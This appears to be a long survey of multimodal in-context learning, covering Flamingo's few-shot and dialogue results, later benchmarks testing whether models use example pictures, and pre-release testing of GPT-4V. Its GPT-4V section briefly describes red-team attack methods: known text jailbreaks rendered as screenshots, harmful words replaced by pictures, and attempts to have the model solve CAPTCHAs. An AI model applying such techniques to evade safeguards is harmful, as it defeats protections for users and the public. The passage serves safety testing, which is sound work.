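Long examples can also add up to more text than the language model can handle. One VisDial example consists of an image and 21 sentences, so 32 examples come to at least 4,096 tokens, twice the length of Chinchilla's training texts. An early version of the paper reports that performance on VisDial fell by roughly 30% between 16 and 32 examples, and the published results stop at 16.

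Larger Flamingo models improved more when given examples. Going from no examples to 32 raised the smallest model's VQAv2 score by 7.9 points and the largest model's by 11.3. This fits the view that few-shot learning comes mainly from the language model, which grew from 1.4 billion parameters to 70 billion while the vision encoder stayed the same. With 32 examples, the three models scored 56.3, 63.5 and 70.0 on HatefulMemes, from smallest to largest, a gradual rise unlike the sudden jumps that Wei and colleagues describe as emergence with scale.

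Alayrac and colleagues also warn that learning from a prompt is "disconcertingly sensitive" to details such as the order and format of the examples. When their zero-shot prompts included one text example instead of two, Flamingo tended to produce answers similar to that example and scored much worse. Using more than two examples helped only a little.

### Conversation from a short script

In DeepMind's announcement, *Tackling multiple tasks with a single visual language model*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) also wrote, "Interestingly, the model demonstrates out-of-the-box multimodal dialogue capabilities". Flamingo accepts images and text in any order, so it can take as input a conversation in which a user sends pictures, even though the team had not prepared it for such conversations.

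Flamingo's "out of the box" dialogue used a script that the team placed before every conversation. The script introduces a human user and "an intelligent visual AI, Flamingo", then gives a short exchange about three pictures. For the first, Flamingo describes a tiny kitten with big ears. The second shows people having dinner, and when the user asks what they are celebrating, Flamingo suggests the end of a successful project, or perhaps a birthday. It identifies the third as a graph of a cumulative distribution. The real user's first picture or message comes after the script, and the model continues the text.

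The script is a one-shot prompt whose example is a conversation. Alayrac and colleagues report that they did not fine-tune Flamingo for dialogue.

The published conversations go well beyond the script. In one, Flamingo reads a street sign in New York, places it at Madison Avenue and East 42nd Street, and names Grand Central as the nearest subway station. The street names were in the photograph, but the station must have come from what the language model had learned about New York. In another, the user sends a triangle and a hexagon as separate pictures and asks which has the larger internal angles. Flamingo answers correctly, although the script contains no comparison between pictures. Flamingo's layers never have direct access to two pictures at once, so the information about the triangle had to pass through the text.

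A third conversation uses the Stroop test, which prints the names of colours in ink of a different colour. People find it hard to name the ink because they automatically read the word. Flamingo gets both the words and the ink colours right and names the test. When asked how it is affected, it replies, "I am not affected by this difference." That reply is a plausible continuation of the conversation and isn't based on any measurement.

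The user sometimes supplied part of the answer. When Flamingo said that a monster in a bowl of soup was made of vegetables, the user told it that the material was a kind of fabric and asked which kind. Flamingo then answered wool.

The team concluded that, after several rounds of dialogue, Flamingo could still answer questions that required the image. The published samples support this, but the team selected them. They therefore show that such conversations were possible, not how often Flamingo would have managed one with an ordinary user.

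### The part of dialogue that DeepMind measured

One of the held-out tests, VisDial, concerned dialogue. The model receives a photograph, its caption and a conversation between two people about the photograph, and has to rank a list of possible answers to the next question. It scores well if the good answers are near the top. With no examples, Flamingo scored 52.0, far above the previous zero-shot record of 11.6 but well below the 75.2 of the best fine-tuned system. Sixteen examples raised its score only to 56.8.

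Flamingo scored only 61.8 on VisDial even after Alayrac and colleagues fine-tuned it for the task. They attribute part of the gap with other teams' models to those teams training on more detailed ratings of the answers. The score may therefore depend partly on knowing how VisDial's judges rate answers, as well as on understanding the picture.

VisDial leaves out most of what makes a conversation difficult. Each dialogue is about a single picture, and people wrote the earlier turns, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. The model also only has to recognise a good reply, not write one. A system could therefore score well and still be unable to talk about a series of pictures. Flamingo's score was modest, but its published conversations looked fluent.

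Free conversation about several pictures therefore had no score. Such conversations are hard to score because a question can have many good replies, and each reply changes what comes next. To score them, the team would have needed people to hold or judge many conversations.

The safety checks had a similar gap, since they tested only captions. DeepMind examined whether Flamingo's captions were worse for pictures of women or of people with darker skin and found no statistically significant difference. It also ran captions through a program that detects toxic language. For everything else, the team reports from experience that it had not seen toxic output in response to inoffensive pictures. It restricted the model to research and advised against using it in products without further analysis.

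Flamingo's abilities differ in how much DeepMind trained for them, expected them and measured them, but DeepMind was the first to report all of them.

| Ability of Flamingo | Trained for? | Anticipated? | Measured before publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples with images | Indirectly, through web pages chosen for the purpose | Yes, as the aim of the project | Yes |
| Learning from examples with videos | No, only from single videos with captions | At least enough for DeepMind to test it | Yes |
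| Ranking replies in a dialogue about one image | Not specifically | At least enough for DeepMind to hold out a test | Yes |
| Free conversation about several images | No | As a possibility | No score, only selected samples |

DeepMind had some reason to expect that Flamingo could hold conversations about images, although the word "interestingly" might suggest surprise. The paper's first version lists dialogue among the abilities that a vision-language model may keep if it is built on a strong, fixed language model. Chinchilla, Flamingo's language model, had learned from web text, which contains plenty of conversations, and leaving it unchanged would preserve its existing abilities. DeepMind did not train Flamingo for dialogue about images or measure its free-form dialogue.

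### Answers that do not come from the picture

The language model that made conversation possible also led Flamingo to sometimes give answers that sounded likely from the question but had no basis in the image. Asked what was on a phone's screen, it answered that it was a text message from a friend. Asked whom a person was texting, it answered "The driver." Alayrac and colleagues distinguish cases where the image contradicts the answer from cases where the question does not fit the image, or the image lacks the information needed to answer it, and the model guesses instead of pointing this out.

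The team suspects that the text patterns Chinchilla learned play a part. If questions about a phone screen usually have answers about a message, a model trained to predict text will tend to give that answer unless the image strongly favours another. The dialogue script may also encourage guessing, since it includes a guess about what a group of diners is celebrating. The team did not test this.

These errors matter most in conversation, because a user who asks about a picture may have no other way of checking the answer. Alayrac and colleagues saw them in open-ended dialogue but had no test of dialogue to measure how common they were. They suggested that better prompts and more examples might reduce the errors. In their announcement, they nevertheless looked forward to visual assistants for everyday life, and in their paper they mentioned possible benefits for people with impaired vision.

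### Learning a task or locating it

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in its prompt or uses them to recognise one from its training, and Flamingo's results raise the same question. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that GPT-3 has already learned a large range of tasks and that the examples mainly help it pick out the right one, which they called "task location". They supported this by writing simple prompts without examples that matched or exceeded GPT-3's few-shot performance. If a plain description works as well as a set of solved problems, the model cannot have learned much from the solutions.

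Alayrac and colleagues thought that this might explain why Flamingo stopped improving, since a few examples would be enough to identify a task and more would add nothing. They also cited experiments on text models by Min and colleagues, in which the format of the examples mattered much more than whether each input was paired with the right output. Flamingo's zero-shot results fit this pattern, since two example answers without pictures were enough to get useful performance.

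Dialogue may be the clearest case. The script, which had three pictures and a single follow-up question, showed Flamingo what kind of text to continue. Everything else was already in the model, since Flamingo cannot have learned to hold a conversation from such a short script and certainly did not learn about the New York subway there.

On OKVQA, the improvement ended after about four examples, as task location predicts. The MSVDQA results fit this account less well, because accuracy rose another 3.9 points between 16 and 32 examples. By 16 examples, the model had surely identified the task as answering short questions about videos. It may have been picking up finer details of the expected answers, such as how specific they should be, but then it was still getting information from the examples after the task was clear.

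The choice of examples also made a large difference on ImageNet, a test where the model assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Flamingo was right 66.4% of the time with 16 random examples, and 76.0% of the time with the 16 most similar pictures from a pool of 5,000. Task location alone cannot account for the difference, because random examples identify the task just as well as similar ones. The improvement does not show that Flamingo learned new categories, either. Similar pictures often have the same label as the photograph being classified, so the prompt may have contained the right answer more often. Flamingo's vision encoder, used without the language model or any examples, did slightly better, at 77.9%.

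A model can also both locate a task it learned in training and learn from the examples in the prompt. In Frozen's test with made-up words, a model might know from training that it should apply names given earlier in the text, but still have to learn from the pictures which object is a dax. Telling the two apart requires tests in which the format reveals as little as possible about the task and the answer depends on the example images. None of Flamingo's 16 tests was designed for this. A year later, *Multimodal C4* listed as an open question whether models could reason flexibly across the images in a prompt or could only use them as a series of separate examples.

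## Do the models learn from the example images? Tests from 2024 to 2026

Flamingo's tests did not show how much of its improvement from examples depended on the example pictures. Since 2024, researchers have built tests that separate the effect of the pictures from that of the accompanying text. Example pictures make almost no difference on ordinary questions about photographs. Several models do learn from the pictures when the task depends on them, though less reliably than from text.

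### What a model can take from the text alone

The example answers in a prompt can help a model even when the example pictures contribute nothing. As with Frozen, the answers can show the model what format to use. They also show which answers are common, so the model can get some questions right by repeating the most frequent or most recent one. Or they may identify a task the model already knows, which lets it answer from the new picture alone. This was one explanation for Flamingo's plateau.

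A task from Zong and colleagues illustrates the difference. Each picture has two digits with a question mark between them, and the model has to work out whether the question mark means plus, minus or times. Suppose the example pictures show 1 ? 3, 2 ? 6 and 5 ? 3, with the answers 4, 8 and 8, and the new picture shows 2 ? 7. Only addition fits the examples, so the right answer is 9. A model that copies either the most common answer or the latest one replies 8. A model that reads the new picture but ignores the examples might multiply and reply 14.

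Researchers can change such a prompt and see how the answer responds.

| Change to the examples | A model that learns from the pictures | A model that repeats the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 |
| Remove the pictures, keep the answers | Has to guess the operation | 8 |
| Shuffle the answers among the pictures | Finds no operation that fits | 8 |
| Show examples of multiplication instead | 14 | Whatever answer is now commonest |

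Some researchers replace the example pictures with black or random ones instead of removing them, to keep the prompt closer to the training data. If removing the pictures makes no difference, the model may be unable to use them or may not need them. To tell which, researchers need a task that a model without the examples can solve only by luck.

### Early studies of standard benchmarks

Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, mainly tested a 9-billion-parameter version of IDEFICS, an open model similar in performance to Flamingo. They gave it 16 examples and removed the example pictures or swapped them for random ones. On questions about images, this lowered the score by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, while replacing the example questions with random ones lowered it by 9.5.

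The paper concludes that text drives this kind of learning and that images have little to no influence, but its own results are more mixed. When IDEFICS classified images, examples without images were hardly better than no examples. In captioning, the example captions alone raised the score by 31 points, and adding their images raised it by another 20.

Baldassini and colleagues also found evidence of shortcuts when they chose examples that resembled the new picture. IDEFICS then classified images much better, but so did a simple vote among the labels of the same examples. When answering questions, the model repeated the last example's answer word for word about 12% of the time, not counting "yes" and "no" answers.

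A general weakness in learning from examples could not explain such results, because examples often substantially improved the scores of the three vision-language models that Zong and colleagues tested on text-only tasks.

### Hundreds of examples

Most early studies used small open models and at most a few dozen examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) tested two of the strongest commercial models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with up to almost 2,000 examples. The 14 datasets included medical scans, satellite images and photographs of animals.

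Gemini's accuracy generally rose by a similar amount each time the number of examples grew tenfold. Its gains on these three classification tasks were among its largest.

| Task | No examples | A few examples | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, 10 categories | 36% | about 43% (10 examples) | 74% |
| Skin disease in photographs, 7 categories | 33% | about 40% (7 examples) | 56% |
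| Eye disease in retinal images, 4 categories | 26% | about 28% (20 examples) | 55% |

Jiang and colleagues do not report a test without the example pictures among their main results, but those results are still evidence against the idea that the text of the examples alone explains the gains. The examples were balanced between categories, so there was no majority label to follow. In the land-use test, ten examples covered each category once, which was enough to show the category names and the answer format. Gemini gained about 31 more points from further examples, which is hard to explain without the pictures.

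GPT-4o improved from 55% to 84% on the land-use task, but its progress was less steady. On many datasets, its performance fell with a few examples and then rose with more. Neither model clearly improved at predicting from a picture of a molecule whether a drug would bind. By 2024, whether examples helped already depended on the model tested. Two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision with 11 billion parameters and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not benefit from them at all.

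### Captions that make the pictures unnecessary

*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) tested seven open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three captioning benchmarks. For each new photograph, the researchers found similar photographs and put them in the prompt with their captions. When they blacked out the example photographs, most models did about as well as before, and two versions of InstructBLIP did better on two of the benchmarks.

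Deleting the photographs instead had mixed effects. When there were few examples, scores dropped sharply for the version of Idefics2 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Black pictures had not caused the same drop, so the researchers suspect that captions without pictures were too different from the web pages in the model's training data. The LLaVA models improved when they received only the captions.

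The study concludes that these models do not "see" the images in their context, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. If the new photograph shows a dog on a beach, the captions of the most similar photographs probably mention dogs and beaches too, so the example photographs themselves add little information. Baldassini and colleagues had found the same with similar examples, but with random ones the pictures mattered a good deal for captioning. The two studies therefore seem to disagree about captions largely because they chose their examples differently.

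The same experiments measured how much training a model to follow instructions can weaken its few-shot ability. After this training, Idefics2 was much better at captioning without examples, but its scores with examples fell by about 20 points. A developer who tests only the finished model may therefore underestimate what it could do earlier in training.

### Tasks that need the pictures

*True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrueMICL, a set of seven tasks designed to be unsolvable without the example pictures. One is a version of the hidden-operation task. In another, the hands of a clock point to two numbers, and the model has to infer from the examples which operation to apply to them, such as multiplication. A third gives made-up names to film characters who appeared after the models were trained. Twenty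 volunteers generally failed without the examples and did better with them.

The researchers tested three open models: Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters), Idefics3 (about 8.5 billion) and Phi-3.5-Vision (4.2 billion). They gave each model four random examples. They also ran GPT-4o on most of the tasks, but not on the version that keeps the text and removes the pictures.

| Task | Qwen2-VL, no examples | Qwen2-VL, text of examples only | Qwen2-VL, full examples | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, full examples |
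|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden operation | 13.7% | 18.7% | 67.3% | 8% | 100% |
| Clock arithmetic | 24.0% | 27.7% | 31.0% | 2% | 87% |
| Odd one out | 41.3% | 46.3% | 86.7% | 26% | 99% |
| Counting objects of one kind | 34.3% | 41.7% | 86.0% | 4% | 96% |
| Sudoku | 88.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 94% | 100% |
| Palindromic numbers | 30.3% | 38.3% | 96.0% | 33% | 97% |
| New characters' names | 23.0% | 24.3% | 83.3% | – | – |

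Qwen2-VL's results do not fit Chen and colleagues' description of current models as largely imitating text. It averaged 41.0% with only the text of the examples and 77.7% with the pictures as well. That description fits the other two open models better. Adding the pictures raised Idefics3 from 29.1% to 42.0% and Phi-3.5-Vision from 27.9% to 44.6%, but much of the gain came from Sudoku and the new names, and both models gained little on most of the other tasks.

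The tasks also differ in how well they test learning from examples. Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o could solve most of the ordinary Sudoku puzzles without examples, which makes that task a weak test. A harder version was a better one, and GPT-4o went from 0% to 91% on it. The clock task may partly measure whether a model can read a clock. Even after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL for it with millions of adjustable parameters, accuracy reached only 49.7%.

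The same models behaved very differently on standard benchmarks. Qwen2-VL scored 78.6% on VQAv2 without examples, 78.7% with only the text of the examples, and 79.1% with both text and images. The images added only 0.4 points on this test, compared with almost 60 when the model had to learn new names, so a researcher who ran only VQAv2 would miss its ability to learn from example images.

### The same puzzle in words and in pictures

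A model may use example pictures and still learn less from them than from text. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, measured this gap with odd-one-out puzzles. Each puzzle contains several coloured shapes, one with an unusual colour and another with an unusual shape. The example answers show whether colour or shape counts. If they are colours, the right answer to a new puzzle might be "gray" and the wrong one "star". Wang and Li presented the puzzles either as pictures or as sentences listing the objects.

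Without examples, the models scored between 39% and 50% in both forms, roughly what they would get by guessing between colour and shape. With four examples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 88.4% on the sentences and 63.6% on the pictures. The gap was 18 points for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, 11 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, and 4 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. All four models did better with examples than without, but they learned less from pictures than from text.

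To find out where the information gets lost, Wang and Li followed attention, which passes information between tokens, through the models' layers:

1. In the middle layers, the answer in each example draws mainly on the right object in its picture. If the answer is "gray", it draws on the gray object. This happens even when the model goes on to get the new puzzle wrong.
2. In those same layers, the last token of the new question takes almost nothing from the examples.
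3. It begins to draw on them strongly only in later layers. By then the link between each answer and its object has become less precise, so the model relies more on whatever stands out in the new picture.

On this account, the model works out the rule but fails to apply it in time. The evidence for the first step is better than for the rest. Attention patterns show where a model draws information from, but they do not prove how it uses that information. Wang and Li therefore also made the models spread their attention evenly over the images. The small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 45.4%, about its level without examples, which suggests that precise attention is necessary. But the larger Gemma model, which scored 48% without examples, fell to exactly zero, so it almost certainly lost more than what it had learned from them.

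Wang and Li then strengthened the models' attention to the relevant parts of the examples while the models were answering. This should help if the models' main difficulty is transferring the rule. But when other researchers later applied the method to a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, its average score over 11 tasks did not change. The explanation may hold only for some models, or the method may be too weak.

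### Overcoming a wrong expectation

The clearest positive findings concern a different use of examples, which is to get models to rely on the picture. Vision-language models often answer from general knowledge when a picture shows something unusual. Asked how many legs a peacock has in an image where it has three, a model tends to answer "2". In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model can't count the legs or can but doesn't. They put other animals in the prompt with the correct counts, such as a dog with five legs and a parrot with two. If the model can count, these examples should lead it to do so.

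They describe the idea as a choice between ways of answering:

$$p(A \mid q, D) = \sum_{s} p(A \mid q, s)\, p(s \mid q, D)$$

Here $q$ is the new picture with its question, $D$ is the set of examples, $A$ is an answer, and $s$ is a way of reaching it, such as recalling how many legs a peacock has or counting those in the picture. Suppose recalling always gives "2", counting always gives "3", and the model recalls 80% of the time. It then answers "3" 20% of the time. If the examples reduce recalling to 10%, it answers "3" 90% of the time, although its counting has not improved. The examples change only the second factor, so they cannot help a model that counts badly.

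The tests covered counting legs, naming colours, identifying the shapes of traffic signs, and judging which way an object faces and where it is relative to another. Wang and colleagues edited or generated pictures in which the usual answer was wrong and mixed them with normal ones. They balanced the answers in the examples wherever possible, so that repeating the most common answer would not help.

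With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters gained 27.2 points on the unusual pictures and 2.9 on the normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the unusual pictures and lost 1.6 on the normal ones. Learning the format should have helped equally with both kinds of picture. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and more evenly across the two kinds. Shuffling the example answers also made little difference to small models, which suggests they were hardly using the content of the examples.

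The result held across five families of open models with roughly 30 billion parameters each. For normal and unusual pictures together, the accuracy gain from 16 examples ranged from 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL to 30.3 points for Qwen3.5. The study included no closed commercial models.

Measurements inside the models support the explanation. With examples in the prompt, the answer drew less on parts of the image that the model represented as "peacock" and more on parts it represented as legs. Wang and colleagues also blocked the "peacock" parts without giving any examples. This raised Gemma-4's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%, a larger gain than from blocking the same number of random parts, so the model had evidently detected more legs than it reported.

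The formula also predicts the limits on how much examples help. Examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. When models counted between 8 and 16 simple shapes, where no expectation interferes, examples did not help reliably and made the answers worse for some numbers. With examples, the two largest Qwen3-VL models became 6 to 7 points less accurate at counting legs in normal pictures of animals, perhaps because they had stopped relying on knowledge that was correct.

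It is less certain that the models learned from the example *pictures*. The questions in this part of the study name the object, so the text alone can show that a dog in these examples has five legs, which might be enough to make a model rely less on what it already knows. The main experiments do not include a version without the example pictures. They show that examples can make a model look more carefully at the new picture, which is different from learning a new rule from the example pictures.

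### Hints in the question

In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) point out that TrueMICL's questions sometimes reveal the rule that the examples should teach. One instruction includes the phrase "the mathematical result of the blue number and the red number", which reveals that the task involves arithmetic. When they replaced this kind of question with a general instruction to look at the examples and answer the final query, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on two of the tasks fell from 78.3% to 44.8%.

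The model could both see the pictures and work out the rule. It scored 99.8% when given the same examples as text, and also when it wrote out the contents of the pictures itself before answering. A user who sees the model fail could therefore make it succeed by asking it to describe the pictures first.

Shabtay and colleagues conclude that vision-language models rely on textual shortcuts and underuse example pictures. But removing the hints had a smaller effect across all 11 tasks in the study than on these two, lowering the same model's average from about 70% to 62%. Relying on a hint in the question is also different from copying answers from the examples, and another of their experiments suggests that the model did little copying. They changed the four examples in each prompt in several ways, using five TrueMICL tasks and the general instruction, and tested both the original model and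 a copy they had trained to learn from example pictures.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B | After special training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.6% | 88.6% |
| Answers shuffled among the pictures | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| Pictures shuffled among the answers | 36.1% | 36.6% |
| Examples of a different rule | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| None | 32.4% | 25.7% |

Shuffling keeps the format and the most common answers the same but breaks the connection between pictures and answers. If the original model had been using only the text, its score would have stayed near 66.6%. Instead, it kept only about 3 of the 34 points it had gained from correct examples, although the wrong pairings may also have misled it. So even without special training, this 8-billion-parameter model learned mostly from the connection between pictures and answers.

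Together, the experiments suggest that the negative findings come mainly from small or early models and from tasks where the example pictures are unnecessary. Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o all use the pictures when a task requires them, but how much they use them varies greatly by task. *UniICL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the number of examples. More examples can help a model with a task that requires finding a rule, but distract it from one that mostly requires looking closely. The paper sorts tasks into six levels according to what the examples contribute, from directing attention to conveying standards of judgement.

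### Training models to use the pictures

If models neglect example pictures because training seldom requires them, better training data should help. Doveh, Perek and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multimodal In-Context Learning for Vision & Language Models*, argued that randomly chosen examples may teach little beyond the format of an answer. They fine-tuned a model on conversations in which every picture and question concerned the same thing, such as colour or location. Earlier turns served as examples for later ones, so the model practised with no examples, then one, then two. The fine-tuned model scored 11.3 points higher on average than the strongest other model they tested.

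Chen and colleagues made a much smaller change, training only around 100 to 160 added numbers that control how much attention the model pays to each picture. This raised Qwen2-VL's average on TrueMICL from 77.7% to 83.0%. But when Shabtay and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-VL-8B, it had no effect on the average over their 11 tasks, and neither did Wang and Li's method. Adjusting attention may correct a weakness of particular models without giving them a general ability.

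Shabtay and colleagues had more success with new data. They created 23,578 puzzles in which the example pictures and answers reveal a rule that the text never states. The puzzles include polygons, coloured grids and arithmetic on triangles. Fine-tuning on them raised three open models' average scores on other visual tasks by 8 to 18 points. It also slightly improved Qwen3-VL-8B's learning from text-only examples. A good part of the benefit came from hiding the rule. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the same puzzles but stated the rule, its gain with four examples was 12.3 points instead of 22.0.

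They repeated the experiment with an older model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, adding the puzzles to its original instruction-tuning data. Its TrueMICL score rose from 18.9% to 39.7%. Adding the same amount of ordinary conversation about several pictures raised it only to 21.5%. Training on multiple images is evidently not enough, which fits the earlier finding that models trained on illustrated web pages can still neglect example pictures.

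The trained model also follows examples that show the wrong rule. With these examples, its score fell to 10.0%, well below its score with no examples. A user who makes a mistake in the examples would probably get worse answers from it than from the original model.

Another variation hides half of the example answers during training, so that the model has to get more information from the pictures. The table compares the results with those of much larger models on five TrueMICL tasks. The scores are averages over prompts with one, two and four examples, all with the general instruction.

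| Model | Clock arithmetic | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.8% | 59.0% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 15.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.3% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the puzzles | 62.8% | 76.2% |
| The same, with half the answers hidden in training | 70.1% | 78.1% |

The small model's lead comes mostly from the clocks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored above 95% on the palindrome and shape tasks. Its low clock score does not mean it is worse than GPT-4o, which scored 87%, because GPT-4o always had four examples and the original question. A single example often fits more than one rule. If the hands point to 2 and 2 and the answer is 4, the operation could be addition or multiplication.

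Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCD*, identified which parts of a prompt affected a large model's answer and trained small models to depend on the same parts. The small models improved by an average of 7.2 points over seven benchmarks. But one of those benchmarks was VQAv2, where Chen and colleagues had found that examples hardly matter, so some of the improvement may have little to do with learning from examples.

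Another approach is to train a model to choose its own examples. In *ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an agent searches a collection, reads the most promising examples and keeps those that add something new. Models trained this way scored 11.6 points higher on average than when they received the most similar examples. With four examples chosen by the agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, scored 3.5 points higher on average over three benchmarks than with examples chosen by similarity. The content of the examples therefore still affects a frontier model's performance, but the comparison does not separate the effect of their pictures from that of their text.

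GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 are the newest commercial models in these studies, none of which includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Shabtay and colleagues did not report results with shuffled or missing example pictures for the Claude models. The studies give scores for the newest models tested on tasks that need the example pictures, but they don't report how much of each score depends on those pictures.

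## GPT-4V and GPT-4o: what testers found before release and users found after

A researcher who builds a test for learning from example pictures already suspects that a model may have this ability, but developers also need to find out what nobody has thought to test. OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, for six months before its general release in September 2023. These testers found errors, risks and uses, some of which OpenAI measured. In October, after the release, researchers published one of the most effective ways to ask GPT-4V about a picture, which is to write numbers on it first.

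### Six months of early access

According to the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and began giving outsiders access in March 2023. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in documents, using text and images from the web and licensed sources, then fine-tuned it to produce answers that human trainers preferred. The company published little else about the data, so outsiders can rarely tell whether OpenAI trained GPT-4V for a particular visual task.

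Be My Eyes, an early partner that makes tools for blind and low-vision people, used GPT-4V in an app feature that describes photographs from the user's phone. Nearly 200 people tested the feature between March and early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000, and they requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

Many of the testers' reports concerned reliability. One tester said the model "very confidently told me there was an item on a menu" that did not exist. DeepMind had noticed the same problem in Flamingo's conversations. OpenAI reports that errors became rarer and less severe during the trial and the model got better at reading printed text, but it gives no error rate. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the app for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street.

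The testers also repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of people they met or came across in social media posts. One had been moved by descriptions of family members, some of whom had died. OpenAI was wary because analysing faces raises privacy and bias problems, but it began working on a way for the app to describe people without naming them. The trial showed how much these descriptions mattered to people, which a test of the model alone could not have shown.

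OpenAI also gave more than a thousand other testers access over three months and studied samples of their prompts from July and August. It had chosen to focus on identifying people, medical advice and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. A fifth of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "who is this?" Some users wanted a diagnosis or advice about medication. OpenAI also looked for prompts like "solve this puzzle", which might be attempts to get past CAPTCHAs. Because the topics were chosen in advance, the analysis was better at showing how common known risks were than at finding abilities nobody had listed.

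### What became a test and what stayed an example

OpenAI measured some of the problems that came up and illustrated others with examples.

| Problem | Where it came up | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Naming people in photographs | Testers' prompts | Refusal rate of more than 98% |
| Solving CAPTCHAs | Testers' prompts | Accuracy test on public datasets |
| Unfounded conclusions about people | Red teaming | Refusal rate of 100% |
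| Invented details in descriptions | Be My Eyes trial | General report of improvement |
| Errors in reading medical images | Red teaming | Examples, and a warning against medical use |
| Errors in identifying chemicals and poisonous foods | Red teaming | Examples |
| Answers that depend on the order of the images | Red teaming | An example |

Red teamers found that an early version of GPT-4V drew unfounded conclusions about people in images. When asked to advise a woman in a picture, it talked about body weight and body positivity. OpenAI collected such prompts from the red teaming, had people review them, and trained the model to refuse such requests. It then measured how often the finished model refused. The refusal rate shows whether the training worked, but not what the model would have answered without it.

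OpenAI's other tests covered risks that it could anticipate. It turned known attacks on its text models into screenshots, and replaced words in harmful requests with pictures, such as a knife for "kill". It also measured how well the model could tell where a photograph was taken.

The findings that were not quantified are more varied. GPT-4V merged two neighbouring labels in a scientific diagram into a term that does not exist. It sometimes confused left and right on medical scans. It misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their molecules, but occasionally recognised a toxic mushroom. When red teamers showed it the flags of two states and asked which state to move to, it favoured the one whose flag came first.

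Some of these weaknesses would have been easy to measure. For example, OpenAI could have tested the effect of order by showing the model many pairs of flags in both orders. Its published measurements mostly concern what the model should refuse or what people might misuse, so harmless oddities were a lower priority. OpenAI expected to discover many more such weaknesses once the public was using the model.

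### A catalogue made by hand

Researchers at Microsoft were meanwhile exploring an early version of GPT-4V to discover what it "might already be capable of". Their paper on large multimodal models (LMMs), *The Dawn of LMMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), has more than 120 figures, most of them showing prompts and the model's answers. The tasks include adding up the tax on several receipts, explaining jokes and estimating damage to cars.

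The team did not use standard benchmarks because GPT-4V's captions were often more detailed than the reference captions used to score them, and because its training data might have included the test questions. To reduce the second problem, the team wrote its own questions and tried to use pictures that either were not online or dated from after April 2023. The team usually gave no examples in the prompt, since these might contain hints.

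Zhengyuan Yang and colleagues say that they selected the results, that some work only with specially designed prompts, and that the abilities may not be consistent. They wanted to record abilities that others might overlook "after a few unsuccessful trials". Like Flamingo's published conversations, such samples cannot show how often a user would succeed.

It took the team five prompts to get GPT-4V to count 11 apples in a picture correctly. A plain request gave 12, and so did asking it to think step by step. Asking it to count row by row gave 11, but only because errors in two rows cancelled out. More detailed instructions gave 15. The model counted every row correctly when told that it was an expert in counting and should make sure the answer was right. The team used this technique elsewhere in the catalogue, but because they tried several prompts on only one picture, the success here may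 have been luck.

*GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected similar discoveries that users had posted on social media. One person photographed a pole covered in parking signs, gave the day and time, and got a correct answer to "Can I park here?" Another built a program in which GPT-4V turned a screenshot of a web page into code and then corrected its own mistakes. GPT-4V also identified the actor Russell Crowe in a single frame from *Gladiator*, although OpenAI had reported that the model refused 98% of requests to identify people in its test. One success does not contradict that rate, but it suggests that the model may respond differently to a famous film scene than to the photographs OpenAI used.

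### Reading a speedometer

*The Dawn of LMMs* describes a test of few-shot learning in which researchers showed GPT-4V a speedometer reading about 9 miles per hour and asked for the speed. They tried four wordings without examples, then added one or two other speedometers with worked answers.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4V's reading (miles per hour) |
|---|---|
| None, with four different wordings | 22, 30, 40 and 40 |
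| One, showing 91 | 71 |
| One, showing 29 | 49 |
| Both | 9 |

GPT-4V answered correctly with two examples after instructions and a single example had failed, but the wording of its answers makes it less certain that the examples brought out an ability. The worked answer for 29 mph explains that the needle is near the mark halfway between 20 and 40, "close to 30 mph but not quite 30 yet". With only this example, GPT-4V gave the same explanation with 40, 60 and 50 in place of 20, 40 and 30. With both examples, it repeated the explanation with 0, 20 and 10, and this time it was right.

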